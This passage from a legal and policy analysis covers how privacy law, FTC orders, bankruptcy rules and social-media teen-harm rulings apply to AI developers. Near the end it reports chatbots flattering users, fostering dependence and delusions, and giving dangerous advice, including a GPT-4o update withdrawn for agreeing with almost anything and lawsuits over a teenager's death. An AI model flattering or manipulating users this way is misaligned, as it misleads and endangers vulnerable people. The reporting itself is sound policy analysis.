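2. The company needs the data, and no less intrusive method would work as well.
3. The rights of the people concerned do not outweigh the interest.

The EDPB accepted in 2024 that this ground could in principle support AI training (Velli, 2024). Under the EDPB's 2026 draft, a developer can improve its chances by filtering out phone numbers, skipping sites used mainly by minors, respecting sites' requests not to be crawled, and publishing its sources.

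Using sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, is harder to justify because the GDPR forbids it in principle, yet a scraper will inevitably collect some. In 2019 the Court of Justice held that the ban applied to Google's search engine only within the limits of what Google could do, chiefly when someone asked it to remove a link. The EDPB thinks similar reasoning may protect a developer that collects sensitive data incidentally and works to keep them out of its training set and its model's answers. The comparison is strained, because removing a fact from a model is much harder than removing a link, which Google can do in a day.

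The best-known court ruling concerns Meta's training plans. In June 2024 Meta paused a plan to train on European adults' public posts after talks with Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its lead regulator in the EU. It resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, an easier way to object and measures to remove identities, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). A German consumer group asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop the training. The court refused, finding that Meta had a legitimate interest and that users could object or make their posts private. The ruling was on an emergency application, so it did not settle the question for Europe. Its reasoning also helps Meta more than it helps a company that scrapes other people's websites, because someone quoted on an old forum may never hear of the developer and so have no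 real chance to object.

Meta is also subject to a rule that may not apply to newer AI developers. The EU's Digital Markets Act forbids the largest platforms, called gatekeepers, from combining personal data across their services without consent, and they cannot rely on legitimate interest instead. The Cologne court decided that Meta's training did not combine data in that sense. By mid-2025 the EU had named seven gatekeepers, including Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent company, but not OpenAI or Anthropic, so the rule did not cover those two.

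Consent works better for chats, since a developer knows its users and can ask them, but it cannot ask the people they write about. AI agents that read a user's email make this gap much wider. On 4 December 2026, the Irish commission disclosed in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model* (2026) that several global technology companies had planned to train on private messages reached through such tools. They dropped the plans after the commission told them that this would breach the GDPR. The commission could prevent the harm because the law was already in place.

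Running a finished model may also need a lawful basis if the model contains personal data. The EDPB (2024) concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, its developer has to show an "insignificant" likelihood that anyone could extract a person's data from it or obtain them through ordinary questions. The GDPR does not cover the operation of an anonymous model, even if the training was unlawful, according to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*. Regulators can still punish the unlawful training. The test gives developers a good reason to stop models from memorising personal details, but those that do so may keep the benefit of data they had no right to use.

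### Purpose limitation

Under the GDPR, a company must collect personal data for a specific purpose and may not reuse it for an incompatible one. In the standard example of a breach, people answered a personality quiz and Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, received the results.

The rule fits chats well. Someone who describes a symptom to a chatbot wants an answer. Training on the conversation or using it to choose advertisements is a further purpose, which the company has to justify separately. An EU taskforce on ChatGPT therefore assessed training on users' prompts separately from the original training on scraped text, as William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB* notes.

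The rule that personal data must be collected for a specified purpose fits general-purpose training badly, because the developer does not know what people will do with the model. The European Data Protection Board's draft recommends that developers at least describe why they are developing the model, for example whether it is for commercial use or research. Almost any company could meet that standard. Once a model has memorised someone's details, its users can use them for any purpose.

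The EU may soon loosen these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which included a GDPR article on AI. Member states' governments, in the Council, reduced the article to an explanatory note in May 2026, restored it in September and approved their text on 21 October. According to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026), the European Parliament had not yet adopted a position, so the GDPR still applies unchanged.

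Under the Council's article, companies developing or operating AI "may" process personal data for a legitimate interest. Max Schrems, the Austrian lawyer who founded the privacy group noyb, called this a "digital expropriation" of Europeans in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026). Noyb reads the article as making AI processing lawful by default, but the wording doesn't go that far, because it refers back to the existing legal ground and its conditions. European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* (2026) objects more carefully that companies now have to define and defend their particular interest, and that legislators would partly do this for everyone who uses AI, whatever they use it for. The article would also cover a platform that licenses its users' posts to an AI developer. If it passes, the purpose limit will be weakest for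 the kind of transfer between companies that made Cambridge Analytica notorious.

### Erasure

People can ask a company to delete their data in many circumstances. This is routine for a database, where an engineer removes the person's rows and, later, the backup copies. Stored chats can be deleted the same way.

A trained model has no such rows. It consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts a little at a time. In simplified form, each step is:

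new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

Each training step adjusts the model's weights using the gradient, which measures how the model's error on the current text would change if each weight changed. The gradient depends on the current weights, which all the earlier text has shaped. Leaving one person's blog out at the start of training would therefore slightly change every later step. Engineers cannot subtract the blog's contribution afterwards, because it is no longer a separate quantity.

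Retraining from scratch without the blog would certainly remove its influence, but it would cost about as much as building the model. Engineers can instead divide the training data into parts, train a separate model on each and retrain only the affected one, which is cheaper but tends to produce weaker models. They can also adjust the finished model until it stops repeating the information, although further training or a clever prompt may bring it back. The cheapest option is to filter the model's answers, which leaves the weights unchanged. The EDPB's draft says that personal data "cannot be easily deleted from a model" with current technology.

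Platform law offers a partial solution. In a 2014 case against Google, the Court of Justice gave people a right to have certain results removed from searches for their names, while the original pages stayed online. A filter on a chatbot's answers similarly hides information without changing the model. If regulators accept that hiding information is enough for a search engine, they could accept it for a model the developer runs on its own servers. They could not rely on it for a model people download, because the person running the copy can remove the filter.

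A company that wrongly keeps a database can delete it years later, but personal data is hard to erase from a trained model, so a person's objection to AI training has most value before the training starts. This is a reason for early rules whether or not regulators were late with Facebook.

### Accuracy

The GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to correct mistakes. On a platform, the mistake is usually in an entry that someone can edit. Chat logs raise no new difficulty, since a log correctly shows what the user typed, and a company can correct any profile or risk score it derives from the log.

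When a chatbot invents a fact about someone, the company may have no stored record to correct. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher, complained to Poland's regulator about false biographical details from ChatGPT. In 2024, noyb brought a similar complaint in Austria, saying that OpenAI had offered to block answers about the complainant but could not correct a wrong date of birth.

The EDPB's draft advises developers to scrape reliable sources, record the date and check samples of the data. That will reduce some errors, but a model trained entirely on true statements can still combine them into a false one. The draft also tells developers to consider the finished model's output, and the accuracy duty would do more good there. A developer could measure how often its model makes false claims about real people, connect it to current sources, and block answers it cannot fix. The law would then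 regulate an error rate, whereas the present duty assumes that a company can correct each piece of data.

### Italy's case against OpenAI

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, has gone furthest in enforcement. After a data breach at ChatGPT, it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italians' data on 30 March 2023. It lifted the ban in April on conditions that included a public information campaign. In November 2024 it fined the company €15 million and ordered a six-month campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet. The Garante found that OpenAI had not identified a legal basis before it began training, had not properly explained its use of data, had no system to check users' ages and had failed to report the breach to the regulator.

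A judge in Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 without ruling on any of these findings. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a main office in the EU answers chiefly to the regulator of that country. Ireland had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary on 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante opened its formal case. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) rejected this argument and held that the whole case should have gone to Ireland, because the Garante had not yet reached a final decision. The judgment could be appealed.

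OpenAI thus benefited, midway through a case, from a rule that the big platforms had long relied on. Legislators could fix this by letting a regulator finish any case it has properly opened. The annulled fine was also the only final GDPR decision on the period of ChatGPT's launch, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati* reports that the Garante also fined the chatbot company Character.AI €158,000, which is tiny compared with the fines on platforms.

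Fines measure only part of what the law achieved. Within weeks of the 2023 ban, OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let people opt out of training and introduced age checks. In August 2024 the Irish commission went to court to stop X from training its Grok chatbot on Europeans' posts, and X agreed to stop permanently. The commission also reviews AI products before launch through a voluntary process, which the Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) calls a "quasi-regulatory sandbox". These interventions changed products quickly, and some came before anyone had suffered harm. But Europe still has few decisions from which a new developer could learn what the GDPR requires.

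### Deleting models in the United States

The FTC deals with the erasure problem more bluntly, by making a company destroy the model. This approach began in December 2019, when the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica, a bankrupt consultancy that had not contested the case, to delete the Facebook data and any algorithms derived from them.

Everalbum, a California company, shows how such an order works against a business that makes AI. Its app, Ever, stored people's photos. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had told users it would not apply face recognition unless they turned it on, when for most users it was on by default. The company used their photos to develop face-recognition technology that it sold to businesses, and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts after promising to delete them. The 2021 consent order contained no fine. Everalbum had to delete:

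- the photos and videos of users who had closed their accounts
- the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without users' express consent
- every face-recognition model or algorithm it had developed with users' photos or videos.

The last item avoids the technical problem of finding one person's influence on a model. It also takes away what the company gained, which a fine may not do if the model is worth more. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, pointed out that earlier settlements had let companies keep technology built with wrongly obtained data.

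The FTC made Everalbum delete its models, but that remedy would be hard to use against a frontier developer. Everalbum's models did one job, and few people depended on them. Deleting a general-purpose model because of one unlawful data source would hurt millions of users and discard what the developer had learned from lawful data. A deception claim would also be harder to bring, because a developer that scrapes a stranger's blog has usually made its author no promises. The current FTC is also reluctant to regulate AI.

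European regulators may have more options. Under Opinion 28/2024, they can order a developer to delete a training set or even a model, according to *The EDPB Releases an Opinion on AI Model Development and Deployment*. The threat of deletion could be most useful while a model is still in development and nobody relies on it.

### Who could buy Character.AI's chats

Character.AI let people talk to invented characters, some of which posed as doctors or therapists. When it filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, its assets included the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The company had barred teenagers from talking to its chatbots in 2025, according to Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*, but it evidently still had their conversations a year later.

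In principle, anyone could buy them if the bankruptcy court approved. The opening bidder was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed on 13 November, the day before Character.AI chose its bid. It offered $10 million in cash, and Character.AI asked the court to keep the name of the bidder's backer confidential, as Legal Reader's *States Challenge Proposed Character.AI Data Sale* (2026) reported.

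The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected that the agreement did not require the buyer to keep Character.AI's privacy promises or honour deletion requests, and that the buyer could resell the data without telling users, according to IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm*. They wanted the court to exclude sexual conversations with minors and chats in which users had disclosed medical problems, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. They relied on ordinary law. A bankrupt company must still obey state law when it manages its property, and the children's privacy law of 1998 generally requires a parent's consent before a company discloses the data of a child under 13.

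Athrappully (2026) reported in *We Do Not Sell Your Personal Information* that Character.AI stated in its policy that it did not sell personal information for money, but allowed disclosure during a business transfer such as a sale of assets. The same problem arose in 2000, when the FTC sued Toysmart, a failed online toy shop that had promised never to share its customers' information and then put its customer list up for sale. The proposed settlement allowed Toysmart to sell the list only with the whole website, and only to a buyer in a related business that would keep the promise. Congress later required bankruptcy courts to consider privacy before approving a sale that would break a company's policy.

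On 2 December, Character.AI announced a deal much like the Toysmart settlement. Smirks and Pangs would buy the platform and keep it running, and would receive adults' data but not the accounts or data of users under 18. According to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*, the bid was worth $32 million in all, the venture fund Octave backed the buyer, and a Delaware judge was due to consider the sale on 7 December.

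Excluding the data of everyone under 18 from the sale gives more protection than the children's privacy law does. It does not protect adults who confided in a "therapist" character, and the terms the judge approves will determine whether the buyer has to honour the old promises. If Character.AI trained its models on teenagers' chats, those chats would still influence the models even though the sale excludes them. A bankruptcy court can keep records from a buyer, but bankruptcy law has no settled way to deal with what a model has already learned from them.

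### Which rules carry over

The fit depends less on the industry than on where the data are.

| Duty | Scraped training text | Stored chats | Facts a model can reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful basis | Carries over, but without consent | Carries over for users, not for the people they mention | Needs a new test of whether the model holds personal data |
| Purpose limitation | Needs rewriting | Carries over | Needs rewriting |
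| Erasure | Carries over until training | Carries over until training | Needs rewriting |
| Accuracy | Carries over in part | Carries over | Needs rewriting |

Lawmakers need to write little new law for stored chats. A developer that keeps users' chats is in much the same position as a social network that keeps private messages, so the existing rules on data breaches, broken privacy promises and the sale of data in bankruptcy apply to it without amendment.

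Legislators need to rewrite the rules on erasure and accuracy as duties about a model's behaviour. A workable version might require a developer to leave a person's data out of its next training run, block the model from outputting it in the meantime, and show how well the block works. That is less than the GDPR promises people now, but a developer could comply with it. The danger is that legislators use the technical difficulty as an excuse to weaken duties that already work. The Council's AI article could do this for chats, because it covers the operation of AI as well as its development.

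Platform law has no counterpart to the test for whether a model is itself personal data, because nobody doubted that Facebook's database held information about people. Orders to delete a model have limited precedent, in a few FTC cases about small systems. To answer these questions, regulators will need technical evidence about what models retain from their training data, which experience with platforms cannot provide.

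## What the social media cases over teenagers established

Regulators could document what Cambridge Analytica did with Facebook's data. It is harder to show that social media damages teenagers' mental health, because genes, family, school and money also affect it, and because almost every American teenager uses some platform, which leaves few non-users for comparison. Researchers had argued about the evidence for years before courts in Los Angeles, Santa Fe and Oakland took up the question in 2026.

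### What the research can and cannot show

The largest studies use surveys. *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (2019), by the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, analysed three surveys covering 355,358 teenagers in the United States and Britain. Researchers using such data must choose which answers count as wellbeing and which differences between families to adjust for, and a careless researcher can end up with whichever choices give a striking result. Orben and Przybylski therefore ran thousands of defensible versions of the analysis and reported the whole range. Teenagers who used more technology reported slightly lower wellbeing, but technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation, and wearing glasses had a stronger negative link with wellbeing.

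That number corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, which is tiny for one teenager but could still mean many extra cases of depression among millions, if the link is causal. Orben and Przybylski also counted television and games as technology. Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues replied in *Underestimating Digital Media Harm* (2020) that this hid a stronger link between social media and low wellbeing among girls. Neither side can tell from a survey that asks everyone once whether time online makes teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers spend more time online.

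Facebook's early history gives better evidence of cause. The site opened at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other American colleges in stages until September 2006, when it admitted the general public. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared students at colleges that had just got Facebook with students at colleges still waiting for it. Access worsened mental health by 0.085 standard deviations on an index of symptoms, a decline they estimated at about 22 percent of the effect of losing a job. Students did not decide when Facebook came to their college, so unhappy students signing up first is unlikely to explain the result.

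Their subjects were older than the teenagers in the lawsuits, though, and they used a much simpler product. Facebook had no Like button until 2009 and no news feed until the last month of the college rollout. Braghieri and colleagues think students were harmed by comparing themselves unfavourably with others. If so, some of the harm comes from social networks themselves, and removing infinite scrolling would not prevent it.

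Other economists have paid people to stop using social media for several weeks. Hunt Allcott and colleagues, in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), recruited 2,743 American Facebook users and paid a randomly chosen group of them to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Their wellbeing improved by about 0.09 standard deviations. A larger trial, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), covered some 35,000 people before the 2020 election. Six weeks away from Facebook improved an index of mood by 0.06 standard deviations, and six weeks away from Instagram improved it by 0.04. The Instagram gain was concentrated among women under 25.

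Random assignment makes these the strongest studies on cause, but they enrolled adults, and the gains were small. They may also understate the effect of a rule for everyone. Someone who quits Instagram alone loses touch with friends who stay, which would not happen if a whole school quit together. Results from smaller experiments vary widely. Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 of them in 2024 and found an average effect that he could not distinguish from zero, and Haidt has disputed how he classified several of them.

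Reviewers have been cautious about the evidence. In December 2023 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded in *Social Media and Adolescent Health* that the literature did not show that social media changes adolescent health across the population. In 2025 Valerio Capraro and colleagues asked more than 120 researchers with opposing views to rate 26 claims. Nearly all accepted that heavy use is correlated with attention problems and addictive behaviour, and that the evidence for age limits and school bans was still preliminary. The US Surgeon General went further in 2026 with a formal warning about screen use that named infinite scrolling, autoplay and algorithmic feeds as likely to do harm. The warning called for action on existing research and did not report a new trial.

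On this evidence, social media's average effect is probably harmful but small, and researchers have measured it better in young adults than in 14-year-olds. The average effect can be small even if a minority is severely harmed, and a lawsuit can be about a single person.

### How a design claim gets past Section 230

Section 230 protects a platform only as the publisher of other people's posts, so plaintiffs' lawyers blame the product's design. Parents who sue TikTok for not removing a video are attacking a publisher's decision and will usually lose, but those who sue because the app is built to keep children awake can argue that TikTok broke the duty of any manufacturer to make a reasonably safe product. Judges in many courts therefore ask which duty the company allegedly broke.

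The leading case is *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), in which the Ninth Circuit let parents sue over Snapchat's Speed Filter, which displayed a user's speed. The parents argued that the filter and the app's system of rewards together encouraged reckless driving. Nevada's highest court applied similar reasoning in 2025 to features meant to keep young people on TikTok for as long as possible. The Third Circuit reasoned differently in *Anderson v. TikTok*, which concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after the app recommended a "Blackout Challenge" video to her. The court treated the recommendation as TikTok's own expression, which Section 230 does not protect. This argument is risky for plaintiffs because the First Amendment may protect a feed that counts as the platform's own speech.

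Judges disagree about whether the feed itself is a matter of design. In October 2024 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in charge of the states' case against Meta, ruled that Section 230 barred the states from suing over infinite scrolling and the display of likes, according to Forsal's *Meta świadomie uzależniła dzieci od platform społecznościowych*. She let them proceed over filters that alter a person's appearance and over Meta's failure to warn of known risks. Her ruling shows that design claims are safest when Meta could fix the problem without touching anyone's posts, as it could by dropping a filter or publishing a warning. Meta can hardly change an endless feed without changing how it presents other people's posts.

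The New Mexico Department of Justice has said that it deliberately wrote its complaint to target Meta's own conduct in designing and maintaining its products, rather than to sue the company as a publisher.

### What the Los Angeles jury found

The Los Angeles case concerned one woman, known in court papers as KGM, who was 20 at the time of the trial. She said she started on YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and was on social media "all day long" as a child, according to Colorado Public Radio's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026). She also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial. Her lawyers argued that features such as the endless feed were built to hook children and, as Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Found Liable in First Social Media Addiction Trial* noted, avoided the content of posts. They had to prove that the companies' negligence was a substantial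 factor in her harm, a lower bar than proving it was the only cause.

On 25 March 2026 the jury found that Meta and Google had designed the two products carelessly and had not adequately warned people of the dangers. Ten of the twelve jurors sided with KGM on every question, according to Good Morning America. A civil verdict in California requires nine. The jury awarded her $6 million, half of it in compensatory damages, with Meta responsible for 70 percent and Google for 30 percent. The other half was punitive, with $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, according to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026).

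The jury decided only that these two products had harmed this plaintiff. Other courts do not have to follow the verdict, and Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed* reported that both companies would appeal. Google has argued that YouTube is a streaming service, not a social media site. An appeals court might also decide that Section 230 should have kept the feed out of the trial.

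The verdict matters more as a forecast, because the case was a bellwether, a test case that shows both sides how juries are likely to respond to a larger group of cases. Roughly 1,600 similar cases were pending. If every plaintiff won as much as KGM did, the awards would total about $9.6 billion. Many would presumably lose or win less, but a company's lawyers have to plan for a sum on that scale.

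### What New Mexico's jury and judge each decided

New Mexico's December 2023 lawsuit against Meta produced two awards. Different people set them on different grounds, but press reports often treat them as one.

A New Mexico jury set the $375 million penalty on 24 March 2026, the day before the Los Angeles verdict, after finding that Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act by misdescribing or hiding the risks of its platforms. The judge told the jurors to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who had used a platform because they were not properly informed, or who would have stayed away if they had known the risks. The jurors counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each. The judge had excluded most of the evidence about harm to the state as a whole to avoid confusing the jurors. The penalty was therefore for deception, and the jury did not have to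 decide whether Instagram causes depression.

That question went to the judge, Bryan Biedscheid, who held a second trial, without a jury, in May. The state claimed that Meta had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as the right to clean air. *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), issued by New Mexico's First Judicial District Court on 6 August, sets out his reasoning. Meta's lawyers had compared the company to a polluting factory, which a court may order to stop its emissions but not to close. Biedscheid adopted the comparison but used it against Meta. In his version, the platforms were the factory, the posts and advertisements were its product, and psychological harm and sexual exploitation were the pollution, which spread to schools, hospitals and the police.

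He found that Meta's platforms were a substantial contributing cause of a mental health crisis among the state's young people. The main statistical evidence came from Zachary Ward, an expert in health science, who analysed a 2023 state survey of pupils. Ward estimated that one in ten New Mexicans aged 11 to 17 had a mental health problem that they would not have had without social media, and that they made up 21 percent of all those with a mental health problem. He adjusted for the other influences the survey measured, but his figures assume that no important influence was left out, which is the usual weakness of survey research. They also describe social media in general, not Instagram alone.

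Twenge testified for the state that most studies following teenagers over time point to the same cause, as do experiments in which people cut back on social media. Three experts for Meta said that the research did not definitively establish a cause. Biedscheid considered their approach too restrictive and preferred witnesses who had weighed all the evidence together, including the experience of a local psychiatrist and of head teachers.

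He could reach that conclusion without contradicting the National Academies, because he was applying a different test. New Mexico's law on causation requires a "significant link" to the harm, even if other causes combine with it, and a defendant can't escape responsibility because its victims were already vulnerable. Poverty and violence had already made New Mexico's teenagers vulnerable, so on this view Meta was responsible for making things worse. A civil court also normally needs only to find a claim more likely true than not, while a scientist would want stronger proof before publishing.

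The evidence on sexual exploitation was more direct and did not require epidemiology to interpret. A Meta document from June 2019 reported that 26 percent of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. In an internal chat in October 2020, an employee said the "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80 percent of the connections between adults and minors that broke Meta's rules.

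Witnesses also described an internal report showing that Meta knew by 2018 that autoplay, endless scrolling and low-value notifications were "addictive-like". According to an internal presentation from August 2022, 18.3 percent of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed signs of problematic use. A duty to disclose such research could have made the 2018 report public three years before the 2021 leak. The 2018 report is the best support in the teenage cases for the claim that early rules would have exposed the harm sooner, whether or not they would have prevented it.

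### What the judge ordered and what he refused

Biedscheid set the second sum, ordering Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to repair the damage, including $420 million for treatment and $90 million for screening. The state's expert had asked for 15 years of funding. Biedscheid allowed five, reasoning that a longer plan would pay for harm that did not yet exist, and reduced the amount further because other companies shared the blame. Snapchat, for example, is the main platform that criminals use for sextortion, threatening to expose a victim's intimate images.

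He also ordered changes to Facebook and Instagram for New Mexicans under 18, who may spend no more than 90 hours a month on the two platforms combined. Meta must stop most notifications at night and during school, hide like counts unless a parent agrees to show them, never recommend a minor's account to an adult stranger, and block adults from messaging minors they are not connected to. One of the orders covers Meta's AI chatbots.

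But the judge refused to restrict autoplay, infinite scrolling and algorithmic recommendations, the features that the state had attacked hardest. He agreed that they encourage compulsive use, and wrote that many teenagers find it "irresistibly compelling to start scrolling". However, he reasoned that changing how Meta presents posts would risk violating the First Amendment and Section 230. Because Meta was the only company before him, a ban would also have put it at a disadvantage and sent teenagers to its rivals. He thought warnings and lessons for parents and pupils were the most he could properly order against those features.

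The design claim therefore achieved less than the size of the awards suggests. It got the state past Section 230 at the start of the case, but the same statute limited what the judge could do at the end. Biedscheid wrote more than once that rules for the whole industry had to come from legislators or the executive. This is an argument for statutes, though it leaves open how early legislators should pass them. Meta said it would appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post.

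### What Meta and the states agreed

The largest case ended in a settlement, without any finding. Twenty-nine states sued Meta in federal court in 2023, and four of them, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, went to trial in Oakland on 18 August 2026. Meta had failed to get the case dismissed before trial or to stop the trial with an appeal based on Section 230. The states were expected to ask for nearly $200 billion. The jury was advisory, so Judge Gonzalez Rogers could have departed from its verdict. She approved the settlement before the fifth day of trial, according to Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms*.

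*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories as having joined the settlement. Florida, New Mexico and Texas are not on the list, but *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states* (Ortutay, Chan and Huamani, 2026) counts 48 states and names only Florida and New Mexico as outside the deal. Anadolu Agency reported that Meta guaranteed about $12.7 billion over ten years and will pay another $5.3 billion if YouTube and TikTok accept similar terms. The guaranteed sum includes the Cambridge Analytica payment and $75 million for the states' costs.

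Several terms resemble the New Mexico order, which came three weeks earlier.

| | New Mexico: ordered by a judge | Settlement: agreed by Meta and the states |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit for under-18s | 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram | Two hours a day across both; a parent can allow more |
| Night | No block on use | Feeds and videos off from midnight to 6 a.m. unless a parent agrees; messages still work |
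| Notifications | Mostly off from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and in school hours | The same |
| Like counts | Hidden unless a parent agrees | Hidden unless a parent agrees |
| Personalized feed | No change | Stays, but teenagers can choose a chronological feed |
| Checking | Meta reports to the court twice a year | An independent auditor reviews compliance for five years |

If YouTube, TikTok and Snap adopt comparable protections, the limit will fall to one hour on each platform and the night block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. In the meantime, teenagers who reach Meta's limit can move to a rival app, which is the problem that worried Biedscheid. Meta must also interrupt teenagers after 15 minutes of continuous use and answer 90 percent of their reports of harmful content within six hours.

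Meta admitted no wrongdoing. According to Hunton, the consent judgment does not set a standard of care or serve as precedent in states that did not join, and it leaves individuals and school districts free to sue. A state can enforce the judgment's terms against Meta, but a lawyer suing another company cannot cite them as proof that endless feeds are dangerous or that Meta broke the law.

The settlement also leaves Meta's business model largely alone, since personalized recommendations and targeted advertising continue. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified for the states, called the settlement a significant milestone but told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Arab News, that it "allows Meta to define harm". He compared the limit to allowing two hours of cigarettes a day. Florida's attorney general called the payments "peanuts". The guaranteed money averages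 about $1.3 billion a year, about 0.6 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Ortutay and colleagues noted that the company's shares closed about 1 percent higher that day.

Nobody has yet tested whether a two-hour limit improves teenagers' mental health. If the auditor publishes enough, the settlement could help researchers find out by letting them compare Florida with the states that joined, which now have different rules, much as researchers once compared colleges with and without Facebook. In New Mexico, Biedscheid ordered Meta to keep its research library open and to let university boards, not the company, decide who may use it.

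### Age limits in Australia and the United States

A rule for teenagers works only if a company knows who is a teenager, and Biedscheid could not solve that problem either. The state wanted strict age checks, but he decided that the 1998 children's privacy law prevented him from ordering Meta to collect personal data from children under 13, even to check their age. 13-year-olds also rarely have the driving licence or record of purchases that people near 18 usually have. He ordered Meta to keep improving its software for guessing ages and to ask suspected under-13s for proof, and called this "far from ideal or sufficient". He pointed out that parliaments rather than courts had made the rules in Australia, Britain and the EU.

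Australia has gone furthest. Since 10 December 2025 the largest platforms have had to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from holding accounts. Companies can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but there are no penalties for children or parents. In January 2026 the government said that platforms had shut off about 4.7 million accounts, which shows the companies could act quickly once a law applied to all of them. That figure counts accounts rather than children, some of whom had several, and it leaves out anyone who opened a new account with a false age or a parent's help.

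Evidence about mental health will take longer and may be hard to interpret. The law took effect across Australia on the same day, so researchers cannot compare teenagers it covers with others in the country it has yet to reach. They will have to compare Australia with other countries, or compare 15-year-olds with teenagers just over the age limit, who may also be affected if their friends lost accounts. The statute requires an independent review within two years.

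American legislators who try something similar must satisfy the First Amendment. In spring 2025 federal judges struck down laws in Arkansas and Ohio that required parents' consent before minors could open accounts. That June, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites. Minors have no right to see pornography, but most of what they read on Instagram is lawful for them. Even so, the justices let Mississippi's broader law take effect that August while the challenge to it continued. In November a federal appeals court let Florida enforce a ban on accounts for children under 14 on platforms with features such as infinite scrolling.

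A Ninth Circuit ruling of September 2025 is hard to reconcile with Biedscheid's order. A California law requires platforms to get a parent's consent before showing a minor a personalized feed, and to hide like counts by default. The court let the feed rule stand for now but blocked the like-count rule because that rule singled out a particular kind of information. Biedscheid did the opposite, treating the feed as too close to protected speech and like counts as open to regulation. The Ninth Circuit does not cover New Mexico, so its ruling did not bind him, and both rulings may change on appeal or as the cases continue.

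Meta has now agreed to hide like counts from teenagers in California as well. The settlement gave the state a protection that its legislature could not impose, but a company that has made no such agreement can still challenge the same rule in court.

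## Do the teenage-harm precedents carry over to chatbots?

OpenAI has no agreement with the states like Meta's. Anyone who wants similar protections for teenagers on ChatGPT has to win a lawsuit or persuade a legislature, and their chances depend partly on how much a chatbot resembles Instagram.

| | Social media feed | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the words | Mostly other users | The developer's model, in answer to the user |
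| What keeps people there | An endless feed, notifications, likes | Flattery, follow-up questions, memory of earlier chats |
| Who can see it | Friends, followers, often anyone | The user and the company |
| How harm may happen | Comparison with others, lost sleep, contact from predatory adults | Dependence on the chatbot, dangerous advice, encouragement of delusions |

Some of the science behind the Instagram cases concerns how children respond to other people's approval. Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist whom the states planned to call against Meta, says that children become hypersensitive to social signals such as popularity from the age of ten or eleven, according to KMUW's *Lights out, Instagram off?* (2026). That is a good reason to hide like counts, but a child talking to a chatbot has no audience to be popular with.

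Any harm that chatbots cause may also be easier to show a jury. A plaintiff who blames Instagram has to explain what years of scrolling did to her, while a family suing over a chatbot may have a transcript. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died, says the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*. A transcript shows what the chatbot wrote to a particular child, which a survey average cannot, but it does not prove that the chatbot caused a death, because someone already in crisis may turn to a chatbot for that reason.

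### Section 230 when the model writes the words

Lawyers suing a social network have to avoid basing their case on its users' posts, but a chatbot's answer comes from the developer's own model, so a plaintiff can sue over the words themselves. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) considers a Section 230 defence highly unlikely to succeed. The counterargument, that a model only recombines what other people wrote, is most plausible when a chatbot repeats a web page almost word for word, and much weaker when it plays a boyfriend or a therapist, because nobody else wrote that conversation.

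The difference also matters when a judge decides on a remedy. Section 230 was one of Judge Biedscheid's reasons for refusing to restrict Meta's feed in New Mexico, but a judge could order an AI developer to make its model less flattering without affecting anyone's posts. OpenAI made such a change in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days of releasing it, after users complained that the model had begun to agree with almost anything.

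### Garcia v. Character Technologies

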